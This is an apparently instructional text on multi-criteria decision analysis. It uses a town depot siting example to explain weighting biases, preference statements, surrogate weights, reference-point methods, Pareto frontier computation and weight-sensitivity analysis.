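Weights also depend on how finely the analyst divides the criteria. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, gave people value trees, diagrams that divided three broad objectives into between three and six measurable attributes. People gave significantly more weight to the parts of the tree with more detail. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less with those that derived weights from judgements of whole options. Weber and colleagues think spelling out an objective makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

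Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and don't move far enough from them. For the depot, B wins when saving and quietness have equal weights. If the analyst splits quietness into daytime and night-time noise and weights the three criteria equally, saving's weight falls from a half to a third, and D wins. Whoever draws the value tree could therefore influence the choice of site without changing the data.

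In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that the earlier studies averaged over large groups. Averages tend towards equal weights, so they can show a pattern that doesn't describe individuals. In a later experiment, reported in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) found that splitting an attribute can either raise or lower its weight. They think people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the attributes and only partly how strongly people feel, and that scaling the weights to add up to 1 then distorts them.

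For example, suppose a councillor gives her least important criterion 1 point, the next one 2, and so on. If quietness comes first, saving gets 1 point out of 3, and D wins. The analyst then splits quietness into two criteria, one for each kind of noise. If she ranks both above saving, saving gets 1 point out of 6 and E wins. If she thinks saving matters more than either one alone, it gets 3 out of 6 and B wins. She might hold either view without changing her mind about quietness as a whole. An analyst can check whether the split affected the result by repeating the questions with a different tree. Pöyhönen also reports that people who understand the method better show less bias.

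### Intervals and rankings

Since exact numbers are so fragile, the analyst may prefer to ask for an incomplete statement of preference. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, use that name for methods that turn such a statement into a set of permitted weights. It might be an interval, such as "a point of quietness is worth between one and two points of saving", which puts $w$ between $1/3$ and $1/2$. Comparing the sites at both ends of that range, as before, leaves B and D.

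A ranking is easier to give. If the councillor says that going from worst to best on quietness matters at least as much as going from worst to best on saving, then $1-w \ge w$, so $w$ is at most 0.5. The scores at the two ends of this range are as follows.

| Site | Score at $w = 0$ | Score at $w = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 55 |
| D | 90 | 60 |
| E | 100 | 50 |
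| F | 45 | 57.5 |

B beats A and F at both ends, and D beats C. No site beats B, D or E at both ends, so stating the preference in one sentence has cut the list from six sites to three.

The sentence's meaning still depends on the ranges of the criteria. If A withdraws and the analyst rescales the criteria, "at least as much" limits $w$ on the original scale to about 0.41. D then beats B at every permitted weight, and only D and E remain.

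According to Punkka, people might prefer rankings to numbers because value judgements can be easier to express in words, and because a group that disagrees about numbers may still agree on an order. The three councillors with weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 could not agree even on an order, since only the third puts saving first. With more criteria, a group can make looser statements, such as "cost is among the three most important".

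If the council says only "at least as much", it needs another rule to choose between B, D and E. Salo and Hämäläinen list several, and these lead to different choices in this case.

| Rule | Site chosen | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible score | E | It can reach 100 |
| Highest guaranteed score | D | It never falls below 60 |
| Smallest possible loss | D | It is never more than 10 points behind the winner |
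| Best at the most weights | E | It wins over half the permitted range |

Salo and Hämäläinen warn that group members may argue for whichever rule favours their own site, so they recommend agreeing on the principles beforehand.

The smallest-loss rule can also reverse its ranking of two options when a third is added. In one example, an option with values of 0.4 and 0.6 on two criteria beats one with 0.6 and 0.3, because the first can lose by at most 0.2 and the second by at most 0.3. Adding a third option with values of 0.8 and 0.1 raises the first option's largest possible loss to 0.4 but leaves the second's at 0.3, so the second now ranks above the first.

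Punkka found that many such rules also depend on how the analyst normalises the scales, and proposed reporting the best and worst rank each option can have. With $w$ at most 0.5, D always comes first or second. B ranges from first to fourth, and E from first to joint last. A council that wanted to avoid a bad result would learn more from these ranges than from E's many wins.

The maximum loss is still useful for deciding whether to ask more questions. If the council chose D now, it could lose at most 10 points by the councillor's own score, so it can judge whether avoiding that loss is worth another round of interviews. Salo and Hämäläinen say that further questions should improve the decision by at least as much as they cost.

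People also contradict themselves. If the councillor says that quietness matters at least as much as saving and then prefers A to B, no weight fits, because A beats B only when $w$ is above $5/7$. The analyst can ask her to withdraw one statement, or prevent the conflict by showing her before each question what her earlier answers imply. A program that deletes statements automatically might remove the one she is surest of. Oppla's guidance suggests that an AI system can help find inconsistencies in stakeholders' statements, but advises against asking it for their preferences, which should come from the stakeholders themselves.

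### Turning a ranking into one set of weights

Some analysts prefer to convert a ranking into exact weights by formula. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, surveys these surrogate weights. Suppose there are $N$ criteria and a criterion has rank $i$, with 1 for the most important. The rank-sum method gives it $N+1-i$ points and the rank-reciprocal method gives it $1/i$, and both then scale the points to add up to 1. The rank-order centroid is the average of all the weights that fit the ranking:

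$$w_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=i}^{N} \frac{1}{j}.$$

For three criteria the formulas give these weights.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Rank reciprocal | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The depot has only two criteria, quietness and saving. If quietness ranks first, the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal methods both give saving a weight of $1/3$, and D wins. The centroid method gives saving a weight of $1/4$, and D and E tie.

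Researchers compare these formulas by simulation. They generate "true" weights, reduce them to a ranking, and count how often each formula recovers the best option. Barron and Barrett reported in 1996 that the centroid did better than equal weights and the other two methods. But the centroid is the average of evenly spread weights, so a simulation that draws its true weights evenly favours it.

Danielson prefers two later methods that he developed with Love Ekenberg. The first combines the rank-sum and rank-reciprocal formulas, and the second also uses statements about how much more important one criterion is than the next. Because these are his own methods, an outside assessment is more useful. A 2024 review by Chergui and Jiménez-Martín, which he cites, favours the second method when people give that extra information but finds no clear best method for a plain ranking.

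### Choosing between actual sites

The analyst can also avoid asking about weights. Greco argues that people are more confident making decisions than explaining them, so it's natural to ask them to compare a few options they know well. UTA, a method from 1982, uses a linear program to find a value function that reproduces those comparisons with as little error as possible. Usually many functions fit, and they may rank the remaining options differently.

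Greco illustrates this with six students marked bad, medium or good in three subjects. A decision maker compares a few of them, and two procedures each pick one function that fits those comparisons. One function gives the fourth student 0.7 and the first and third 0.8. The other gives all three 0.83, even though the first and third students each match the fourth in two subjects and do better in the remaining one.

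Robust ordinal regression keeps all the functions that fit the stated preferences. One option is necessarily preferred to another if every such function ranks it at least as high, and possibly preferred if at least one does. Suppose the councillor prefers D to B and B to E. For a weighted sum, $w$ must then lie between $5/13$ and $4/9$, or about 0.38 and 0.44. D comes first throughout this range. E also ranks above C, and C above A, although she never compared those pairs. Whether F ranks above or below C and E depends on the exact weight.

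This result depends on assuming a weighted sum. Robust ordinal regression usually allows any additive function in which a higher value on a criterion never counts against an option. For example, a councillor might think that a quietness of 60 is quiet enough and see no difference between sites that score 50 or less. She could prefer D to B because D is quiet enough, and B to E because B saves much more. But her favourite would be C, which is also quiet enough and saves more than D. C never wins under a weighted sum, so if the analyst assumed a weighted sum, he or she would draw the wrong conclusion from the councillor's two choices.

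Corrente, Greco and Zappalà (2024), in *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression*, also collect the strength of each preference. People put cards for the options in order and add blank cards between them to show larger gaps. In one example, someone ranks four regions that are described by three criteria. They place five blank cards between an imaginary region worth zero and the worst region, then two, five and two between each region and the next best. Each gap counts as one more than its number of blanks, so the regions get values of 6, 9, 15 and 18. A linear program then finds criterion weights of 0.471, 0.176 and 0.353, which reproduce the proportions exactly for three regions and miss slightly for the fourth. Corrente and colleagues extend the method to people who aren't sure how many blanks to use, and to the whole set of functions that fit the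 preferences.

An even simpler way to state a preference is to reject an option. Tervonen, Liesiö and Salo study organisations that fund several projects at once in *Modeling project preferences in multiattribute portfolio decision analysis* (2017). When a manager rejects a project, the researchers keep only the weights at which no optimal portfolio includes it. By the same logic, a councillor who rejects A and E must have a $w$ between $1/4$ and $5/7$, which leaves B and D.

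Tervonen and colleagues assume that such statements reveal something meaningful about trade-offs, and they admit this is debatable. The councillor may have rejected A because she would never accept a quietness of 0, however much money it saved. The limit of $5/7$ would then describe a rate of exchange she doesn't have.

### Thresholds and targets

She could express that objection as a threshold. Requiring a quietness of at least 50 removes A and F, however much they save. The council then needs a further rule to choose between B, C, D and E. If it takes the largest saving, it gets B. A threshold also rules out near misses along with complete failures. F falls short by only 5 points, but the council still loses the site that would have spared the market square.

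An aspiration level is a target that the councillor hopes to reach and can change after seeing what is possible. In *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, Dujardin and Chadès (2016) ask the decision maker for a target on each criterion. The computer finds the feasible option closest to the targets, and the decision maker revises them until satisfied. In one of their problems, managers choose between four actions every year for 20 years to protect two endangered species on the same coast, sea otters and the abalone they eat. Earlier researchers had put weights on the two species. Dujardin and Chadès object that weights are hard to interpret, and that a weighted sum favours extreme solutions and lets gains on one criterion fully offset losses on another.

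For the depot, the councillor might ask for a saving of 60 and a quietness of 70, though no site provides both. If the computer measures closeness by the largest shortfall, it returns C, which misses both targets by 10. B misses the quietness target by 20, and D misses the saving target by 30. So she can reach C by naming targets, although no weights in a weighted sum would select it.

If she then raises her quietness target to 90, C and D each have a largest shortfall of 30, so they tie if a point of saving and a point of quietness count equally. Dujardin and Chadès instead make criteria comparable by dividing each one by its range. Once A has withdrawn, 30 points is more than half of the remaining range of quietness but only three-eighths of the range of saving, so D's shortfall is smaller and the computer returns D.

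## How is a Pareto frontier computed and read?

A planner can find the frontier among six sites by comparing every pair by hand, but needs a program for millions of possible road routes. Most optimisers can maximise only one number at a time, so the usual approach is to solve a series of single-score problems, each of which returns one point on the frontier. Methods for setting up these problems differ in which points they can reach and how evenly they spread them.

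### Varying the weights

The most common method is to choose a set of weights, find the option with the highest weighted sum, then change the weights and repeat. Wierzbicki (1979), in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*, traces the use of weights to Pareto's 1896 work.

This method can reach the whole frontier if the problem is convex, because every option on the frontier then has the highest weighted sum under some set of weights (a theorem stated in Williams and Cai, 2024, *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems*). A problem is convex here if mixing the results of any two options, in any proportions, gives a result that some available option matches or beats.

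The reason is visible on a chart with saving on the horizontal axis and quietness on the vertical axis. All points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line with slope $-w/(1-w)$, and raising the score moves the line outwards. The highest-scoring option is the last one the line touches. A convex frontier bulges outwards everywhere, so each point on it has a straight line that touches the frontier there without crossing it, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

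The depot problem isn't convex, because the town has to pick one whole site. Site C, which never wins a weighted sum although it is on the frontier, lies in a dent between B and D. Take 40% of B's results and 60% of D's. The mixture has a saving of 50, the same as C, and a quietness of 74, compared with C's 60. Its score is

$$0.4\,S(B) + 0.6\,S(D) = 50w + 74(1-w),$$

while C's is $50w + 60(1-w)$. The mixture scores higher at every $w$ below 1. Since its score is an average of the scores of B and D, at least one of those sites must also beat C. At $w = 1$ only saving counts, and B saves more. An option that does win at some weights is called a supported option, and C is unsupported.

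If the town could split the depot between B and D and get results in proportion to the split, it could have the mixture, and C would be dominated. But many practical problems consist of choices that can't be split. Williams and Cai's examples include the travelling salesman problem, in which the computer has to find a good route through a list of cities.

The theorem also allows weights of zero, which can cause a different error. Suppose there were a seventh site with a saving of 10 and a quietness of 100. It would dominate E, but at $w = 0$ the two would tie, and the computer might return E. An option like E, which no other option beats on every criterion at once, is called weakly efficient.

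### Why even steps in weight give uneven points

Even on a convex frontier, the choice of weights matters. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) explains why evenly spaced weights usually don't produce evenly spaced points. Each choice of weights leads to the place where the frontier has a particular slope. Where the slope changes quickly, many different weights lead to nearly the same place, and where it changes slowly, a small change in weight can skip a long stretch of the frontier.

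Suppose the town could build anywhere along a road, and the frontier was the smooth curve

$$\text{quietness} = 100 - \frac{\text{saving}^2}{100}.$$

The weighted sum is then highest at a saving of $50w/(1-w)$, up to the maximum of 100. An analyst who tries eleven weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, gets these points.

| $w$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
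| Saving | 0 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 33.3 | 50 | 75 | 100 |

The last four weights all return the same endpoint, and the analyst sees no options with savings between 75 and 100. Getting savings of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 would require weights of 0, 0.33, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.67, which are hard to guess without knowing the curve.

One remedy is to let the results determine the next weight. For the depot, the computer starts with A and E, the best sites on each criterion. They tie at $w = 0.5$, so it looks for the best site at that weight and finds B. It then uses the weight at which B and E tie, about 0.38, and finds D. It repeats this for each remaining pair of neighbours and finds no site that scores better at the weight where they tie, so it stops. It has then found every supported site without trying arbitrary weights. For convex problems with two criteria, *Solving Bicriterion Mathematical Programs*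 shows that an algorithm that continuously adjusts the weight produces the relevant part of the trade-off curve as a by-product.

Another remedy, normal boundary intersection, also comes from Das and Dennis. The computer draws a line between the two ends of the frontier, marks evenly spaced points on it, and moves outwards from each mark at a right angle until it reaches the boundary of what is possible. This spreads the points much more evenly. But de Weck and Willcox warn in their lecture slides at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that if the boundary is dented enough, some of the points will be dominated and the analyst will have to filter them out.

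### Setting limits on all criteria but one

The ε-constraint method can reach C. It maximises one criterion and turns the others into minimum requirements:

$$\text{maximise } f_1(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_i(x) \ge \varepsilon_i \text{ for } i = 2, \dots, n.$$

If the town requires a quietness of at least 55 and maximises saving, only C, D and E qualify, and C saves the most. The dent between B and D does not affect this choice, because the method does not compare C with a mixture of B and D.

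By raising the requirement step by step, the computer can find the whole frontier:

1. With no requirement, the cheapest site is A, which has a quietness of 0.
2. With a quietness above 0, it is B, which has 50.
3. Above 50, it is C, which has 60.
4. Above 60, it is D, which has 90.
5. Above 90, only E is left.
6. Nothing has a quietness above 100, so the search ends.

This took six runs for five sites. If two sites tie on saving, the computer should choose the quieter one. Otherwise, it may return a dominated site.

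The method needs much more computation as criteria are added. With five criteria and ten possible requirements on each of the four constrained ones, there are 10,000 combinations to try, and many may have no solution. Liu and Vicente (2021) list such infeasible requirements among the method's drawbacks in *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization*. A council that asked for a quietness of 95 and a saving of 20 would learn only that no site provides both, not which sites come close.

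### Aiming at a target

In the reference-point method, the councillor names aspiration levels and the computer always returns a solution. Suppose she asks for a saving of 75 and a quietness of 80, and the computer again measures closeness by the largest shortfall.

| Site | Saving minus 75 | Quietness minus 80 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +25 | −80 | 80 |
| B | +5 | −30 | 30 |
| C | −25 | −20 | 25 |
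| D | −45 | +10 | 45 |
| E | −75 | +20 | 75 |
| F | −5 | −35 | 35 |

C wins, because it misses neither target by more than 25.

This differs from finding the site nearest to the target, which can select a worse site. Suppose the councillor lowers her targets to a saving of 60 and a quietness of 40. F exceeds them by 10 and 5, and B exceeds them by 20 and 10, so F is nearer. Minimising distance would select F, even though B is better on both criteria. Wierzbicki (1998), in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support*, makes this criticism of goal programming, an older method that minimises distance. He compares a good program to an ideal member of staff who, on finding the boss's targets easy to meet, keeps working to beat them.

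His solution is an achievement function, which has no upper limit at the target. With targets $r_i$, a simple version is

$$\sigma(x) = \min_i \big(f_i(x) - r_i\big) + \rho \sum_i \big(f_i(x) - r_i\big),$$

and the computer maximises it. The first term is the worst result relative to its target. At targets of 60 and 40 it is 10 for B and 5 for F, so B wins. The second term, with a small positive $\rho$, breaks ties so that the computer doesn't return weakly efficient options.

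If $\rho$ is too large, the second term does more than break ties. At the councillor's first targets, C scores $-25 - 45\rho$ and B scores $-30 - 25\rho$, so C wins only if $\rho$ is below 0.25. If $\rho$ is above 0.5, no targets will return C. Wierzbicki's general rule is that the function can only return options from which no move gains more than $1 + 1/\rho$ points on one criterion for each point lost on another. When $\rho$ is 0.5, this limit is 3, which is exactly the rate for moving from C to B (30 points gained and 10 lost). He regards the rule as useful because most people wouldn't insist on keeping a tiny advantage on one criterion when giving it up would bring a large gain on another, but whoever sets $\rho$ is making that judgement for them.

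Many optimisers require linear formulas, and a minimum isn't linear, so Dujardin and Chadès use the standard trick of adding a new variable $z$. They require $z$ to be no greater than any of the differences $f_i(x) - r_i$ (each divided by the range of its criterion), and maximise it together with the tie-breaking term. At the best solution, $z$ equals the smallest difference. An ordinary linear-programming solver can then handle the problem. Dujardin and Chadès also say that an interactive method should return only undominated options and be able to return every one of them. The reference-point method meets both requirements, but the weighted sum fails the second.

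### How the score affects which compromises appear

A method may be able to reach an option but hardly ever return it. Frommann studied this in 2026 using two artificial frontiers with exactly known formulas, one convex and the other concave throughout. For each of four kinds of score, he varied the main setting from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and recorded which point scored best.

On the dented frontier, the weighted sum returned only the two ends. Frommann's formula implies that the winner jumps from one end to the other as the weight passes 0.5. On the convex frontier, the weighted sum can reach every point, but the formula implies that 52 of the 99 weights lead to one of the two ends. A planner who saw only those results might think that the sensible choices were mostly extreme.

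With the weighted Tchebycheff score, which uses the largest weighted shortfall, the chosen options were spread over almost all of the dented frontier. The third score used desirability functions to convert each criterion to a number from 0 to 1, raised each number to the power of its weight, and multiplied the results. An option with a zero on any criterion therefore got a zero overall, and the chosen options clustered around the balanced middle.

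His formulas give similar differences for site C.

| Score | Weights on saving at which C wins |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | None |
| Desirability functions | 0.299 to 0.315 |
| Largest weighted shortfall | 0.364 to 0.5 |

Someone who tried ten evenly spaced weights with desirability functions could easily miss C and would have no reason to suspect it existed.

The fourth score used fuzzy logic, which lets a criterion be partly "desirable", partly "tolerable" and partly "undesirable", and combines these labels using written rules. The user also names a reference compromise, and criteria count as tolerable when they are near it. Under one rule, the result was tolerable if both criteria were. On the dented frontier, this score always returned the same end, whatever reference the user named. When Frommann changed the rule so that two tolerable criteria gave a desirable result, the choices followed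 the reference and spread almost evenly along the frontier. He then added a second rule that made the result undesirable if either criterion was, and the choices clustered narrowly in the middle. A council may find rules in words easier to discuss than weights, but these results suggest that the effects of such rules are hard to predict without testing.

Frommann concludes that no score is best for every purpose and that choosing one is not a neutral technical step. His test covers only two criteria and two smooth frontiers, with several settings fixed, so the exact patterns he found may not hold for other problems. The fuzzy score also had an advantage, because he placed its reference points on a frontier he already knew, whereas in practice a decision maker would have to supply them.

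### Evolutionary search

All of these methods need a solver that can find the best option for a given score, but sometimes there is no formula for the solver to use. For example, a traffic simulator might calculate the cost and noise of any road layout without showing how to improve it. Analysts then often use evolutionary search, which keeps a population of candidate designs and improves them by trial and error. Its main advantage is that a single run can find many frontier options instead of one (Deb and Guha, 2025, *Finding Multiple Alternate Solutions Using Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization*).

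The best-known version is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm. It works like this:

1. The computer generates a random population of designs and measures each one on every criterion.
2. It sorts them into layers. The first layer contains the undominated designs, the second contains those that would be undominated if the first layer were removed, and so on.
3. It picks parents, preferring better layers and, within a layer, designs that have few close neighbours.
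4. It combines pairs of parents and makes small random changes to produce new designs, and measures those too.
5. It pools old and new designs, sorts them again, and keeps the best layers until the population is back to its original size. If only part of a layer fits, it keeps the designs in the emptiest parts of the frontier.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the analyst stops it.

For the depot, designs A to E would form the first layer and F the second. The method needs no weights and works even where the frontier has a dent, because the computer only checks which designs dominate which. The preference for isolated designs keeps the population spread out.

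The result is an approximation. Liu and Vicente wrote in 2021 that nobody could prove under reasonable assumptions that NSGA-II converges to the true frontier, and that it was slow in practice. It can also need many simulations, such as 20,000 for a population of 100 over 200 rounds. Each simulation of the wastewater plant that Hartikainen and Ojalehto studied took 11 seconds, so 20,000 would take about two and a half days on one computer.

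### How the frontier grows with the number of criteria

Dominance removes fewer options as criteria are added. An option that is undominated on two criteria stays undominated when a third is added, unless another option ties with it on the first two. Dominated options may also join the frontier, as the Lincoln did when the buyer also wanted a big car.

We can calculate how fast this happens in a simple case. Suppose there are 1,000 options, and their results on each criterion are random and independent. Line them up from best to worst on the first criterion, so that an option can only be dominated by one ahead of it. With two criteria, the option in position $k$ is undominated if it does better on the second criterion than all the options ahead of it. The chance of that is $1/k$. The average number of undominated options is therefore

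$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac{1}{1000} \approx 7.5.$$

With three criteria, the option in position $k$ has to be undominated on the other two criteria among the first $k$ options. On average $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/k$ of those options are, so its chance is that sum divided by $k$. Adding up the chances gives about 29. In general, if $N_m(n)$ is the average number of undominated options among $n$ when there are $m$ criteria, then

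$$N_m(n) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{N_{m-1}(k)}{k}, \qquad N_1(k) = 1.$$

| Criteria | Undominated options out of 1,000 | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | about 24 |
| 3 | 29 | about 400 |
| 4 | 76 | about 2,900 |
| 5 | 157 | about 12,000 |
| 8 | 537 | about 144,000 |

Real criteria are rarely independent. If they conflict, as saving and quietness usually do, the frontier is larger. Six sites with independent random scores would have between two and three undominated ones on average, but the depot example has five. If good results on one criterion tend to come with good results on the other, the frontier is smaller.

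A person can discuss each of seven options before picking one, but not each of 157. Someone who tried would probably fall back on a shortcut, such as looking at one criterion first. A council that adds criteria to be fair to everyone could therefore end up with a list so long that it makes the real selection informally.

A small sample of the frontier can help, but Roy and colleagues point out that a representative sample also becomes too large as criteria are added. They also note that frontiers can have thin spikes that are hard to sample. Dujardin and Chadès recommend that when a problem may have more than three criteria, analysts search for one good compromise at a time rather than compute the whole frontier.

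The same growth weakens NSGA-II. With eight criteria, more than half of a large random population may be in the first layer, so sorting barely separates good designs from bad ones. Williams and Cai cite a comparison in which separate single-score searches worked better than NSGA-II when there were many criteria, because those searches don't rank by dominance. Giagkiozis and Fleming (2015), in *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization*, note that as the number of criteria grows, people often recommend such methods, which split the problem into many single-score problems. The analyst then has to choose a score and a set of weights again, which brings back the problems described above.

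### Displays and navigation

A chart of two criteria shows the whole frontier. For more criteria, one can use a parallel-coordinates plot, which has a vertical axis for each criterion and a line across the axes for each option. Where two lines cross between neighbouring axes, the two options rank in opposite order on those criteria, as B and D do on saving and quietness. With 157 options, the lines are usually hard to follow.

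Interactive Decision Maps, a technique that Alexander Lotov and his colleagues developed, draws the frontier more like a contour map. Suppose the town adds a third criterion, journey time. The map has saving on one axis and quietness on the other, with a coloured contour for each limit on journey time. The 20-minute contour shows the best combinations of saving and quietness available if journeys take no longer than 20 minutes. Relaxing the limit to 30 minutes can only add options, so the 30-minute contour lies on or outside the 20-minute one. The wider the gap between them at any point, the more saving or quietness the town must give up there to keep journeys within 20 minutes.

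Sliders control limits on a fourth and fifth criterion, and the map changes as the user moves them. The program can also animate the map by moving a slider itself. To make this quick, the computer approximates the set of possible results beforehand, including every result that is worse than a possible one. Adding these leaves the frontier unchanged but makes its slices much simpler to draw. The user then clicks on a point that looks good, and the computer finds a decision that achieves it. The technique works for up to about eight criteria, although a user with several sliders sees only a small part of the frontier at a time.

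A user can explore the frontier by setting targets, without first mapping all of it. In 1979, Wierzbicki observed that supermarket shoppers look for particular items rather than comparing whole baskets of goods. He himself would go in for milk, sugar, bread and a shirt for his son, and might also buy a toy if he had money left. He thought that managers decide similarly, so he preferred to ask them for targets rather than weights. In *An Implementation of the Reference Point Approach for Multiobjective Optimization*, Kallio, Lewandowski and Orchard-Hays (1980) used this approach to produce a series of frontier solutions for the user to consider, without assuming a utility function for the user's preferences.

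To help users set realistic targets, programs often show the utopia point, which combines the best value on each criterion, and the nadir point, which combines the worst values found on the frontier. For the depot these are $(100, 100)$ and $(0, 0)$. The utopia point is easy to compute because it takes only one search per criterion. A common shortcut for the nadir is to take the worst values among the options that win those searches. This works for two criteria but can fail for three. Suppose four options score $(10, 5, 5)$, $(5, 10, 5)$, $(5, 5, 10)$ and $(9, 9, 1)$. All are on the frontier. The first three win the searches, so the shortcut gives 5 as the worst value on the third criterion, but the true worst is 1. A user who relied on the shortcut wouldn't know that accepting 1 on the third criterion would allow 9 on both of the others.

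### What a bend in the curve means

People often notice a bend, or knee, in a frontier where the rate of exchange changes sharply. The depot's frontier has these rates.

| Move | Saving given up | Quietness gained | Quietness per point of saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
| B to C | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |
| C to D | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| D to E | 30 | 10 | 0.33 |

The frontier bends outward at B. Up to B, each gain in quietness requires only a small sacrifice in the other objective, but just past B it requires a much larger one. B therefore suits people who value quietness quite differently. Someone who prefers A to B must care very little about noise.

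The bend at B describes only what the sites offer, so a resident who cares enough about quiet may still prefer D. Judging the bend by the next step alone can also make it seem that nothing beyond B is worth having. Going from B to C gains only a third of a point of quietness for each point of saving given up, but going straight from B to D gains 0.8. Wierzbicki separates local rates of exchange from global ones because on a dented frontier a distant option may offer a better rate than any nearby one.

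How sharp a bend looks also depends on the chart's proportions. A frontier shaped like a quarter circle has no distinct bend, because it curves equally everywhere. Doubling the chart's width turns it into part of an ellipse, which bends most sharply at its right-hand end. Software that picks the point of greatest curvature would then recommend the option with nearly the largest saving. If the chart were made twice as tall instead, the software would recommend one of the quietest options.

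Gaps between plotted points can also mislead. No site has a saving of 50 and a quietness of 74, although a smooth line drawn through B and D would pass through that point. On the road with the curved frontier, an analyst who tried eleven evenly spaced weights would see an empty stretch between savings of 75 and 100, although the town could build anywhere along it.

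## What does varying the weights show?

If there is a frontier but no agreed weight, an analyst can run a weight sweep, which works out which option would win at every weight someone might choose. The sweep produces a short list of weights at which the winner changes. The councillors then only have to decide whether their weight is above or below each of these, which may be easier than agreeing on an exact weight.

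### Where the winner changes

Each site's score is a straight line when plotted against $w$, so the analyst can calculate exactly where the lines cross.

| Weight on saving | Best site | Value of a point of quietness, in points of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | E | More than 3 |
| 0.25 to 0.444 | D | 1.25 to 3 |
| 0.444 to 0.714 | B | 0.4 to 1.25 |
| Above 0.714 | A | Less than 0.4 |

Few people could say whether the weight they give a criterion is 0.43 or 0.46, but a councillor may well know whether she would give up 1.25 points of saving for one point of quietness.

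With more than two criteria, raising one weight means lowering others. In *Robustness and Visualization of Decision Models*, Bregar, Györkös and Jurič (2009) lower them all in proportion. Let $d_j$ be criterion $j$'s share of the weight that the other criteria have between them. Options $x$ and $y$ then tie when

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i} = \frac{\sum_{j \ne i} d_j\,\big(f_j(y) - f_j(x)\big)}{f_i(x) - f_i(y)}.$$

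For B and D, the right-hand side is 40/50, which gives $w = 0.444$. If the right-hand side is negative, one option stays ahead at every weight, as B does against F.

Six sites make 15 pairs, and every pair except B and F ties at some weight. These ties occur at 11 different weights, but the winner changes at only three of those weights. An analyst who calls a result "sensitive" therefore needs to say which part of it changes. In *Uncertainty Analysis Methods For Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, Hyde (2006) describes three kinds of stability that Mareschal distinguished in 1988: the whole ranking stays the same, the top of the ranking stays the same, or the same group of good options stays ahead of the rest. A and E tie at equal weights, so even the slightest change in $w$ breaks the tie and alters the ranking. B stays first for $w$ from 0.444 to 0.714, and B and D remain the top two, in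 either order, from 0.385 to 0.529.

A sweep is also easy to show to people with no training in the subject. In *Bounded rationality and multicriteria decision aiding*, Kaliszewski (2025) recalls advising a bank that was buying risk software around 2000. After 11 months of preparation, the bank had three bids and two criteria, cost and technical viability, and no bid dominated another. At a four-hour meeting, the executive board watched an arrow on an Excel chart jump from one bid to another as the weights changed, then asked to have the chart on their own laptops. The board made the final decision in private, so nobody outside it knows how much the sweep influenced the choice. Kaliszewski had wanted to use a Tchebycheff score but never got the chance to present it. The chart used a weighted sum, so the arrow could never have pointed to a bid in the position of site C.

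Kaliszewski also warns that people who give two criteria weights of 1 and 2 tend to wrongly expect results in roughly that proportion. At $w = 0.72$, for example, quietness has 28% of the weight, yet the winner is A, which has no quietness.

### The smallest change that unseats the winner

At equal weights B wins. D draws level if $w$ falls by 0.056, to 0.444, and overtakes B below that. A draws level only if $w$ rises by 0.214. If a point of saving is worth £10,000 a year, D draws level with B when a point of quietness is worth £12,500.

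With many criteria, finding the smallest change is an optimisation problem of its own. Suppose $x$ wins at the current weights $w$. For each rival $y$, the computer looks for new weights $v$ that

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i (v_i - w_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i v_i f_i(y) \ge \sum_i v_i f_i(x), \quad v_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i v_i = 1.$$

The most concerning rival is the one that needs the smallest change in the weights. Hyde credits this least-squares version to Barron and Schmidt in 1988. Other researchers add up the absolute changes instead, which turns the task into a linear program. The closest rival can differ between the two measures, because squaring penalises one large change more than several small ones.

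The gap between two scores is a poor guide to how much the weights must change to reverse their order. Bregar and colleagues compared five software architectures and expressed the smallest such change as a robustness score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that no weights can unseat the winner. On administrative tools, the best architecture led by 0.79 to 0.73, and its robustness was 0.91. On business intelligence, the lead was slightly larger, at 0.89 to 0.82, but the robustness was only 0.15. On support for business rules, the winner led by 0.61 to 0.60, yet no weights could reverse the order.

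Someone still has to judge whether the new weights are reasonable. In the overall comparison of the architectures, the smallest change in weights that produced a different winner raised the weight on costs from 0.28 to 0.60. Bregar and colleagues considered 0.60 unacceptable, so they had a reason to trust the original winner. For the depot, many residents might accept a rate of 1.25 points of saving for a point of quietness, so B's lead over D is fragile.

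Hyde's main complaint about these methods is that they change only the weights, although the measurements may also be wrong. If the noise survey scored B's quietness 5 points too high and D's 5 points too low, B and D would tie at equal weights once those errors were corrected. Hyde's own version adjusts the weights and measurements together when searching for the smallest change.

### Changing several weights at once

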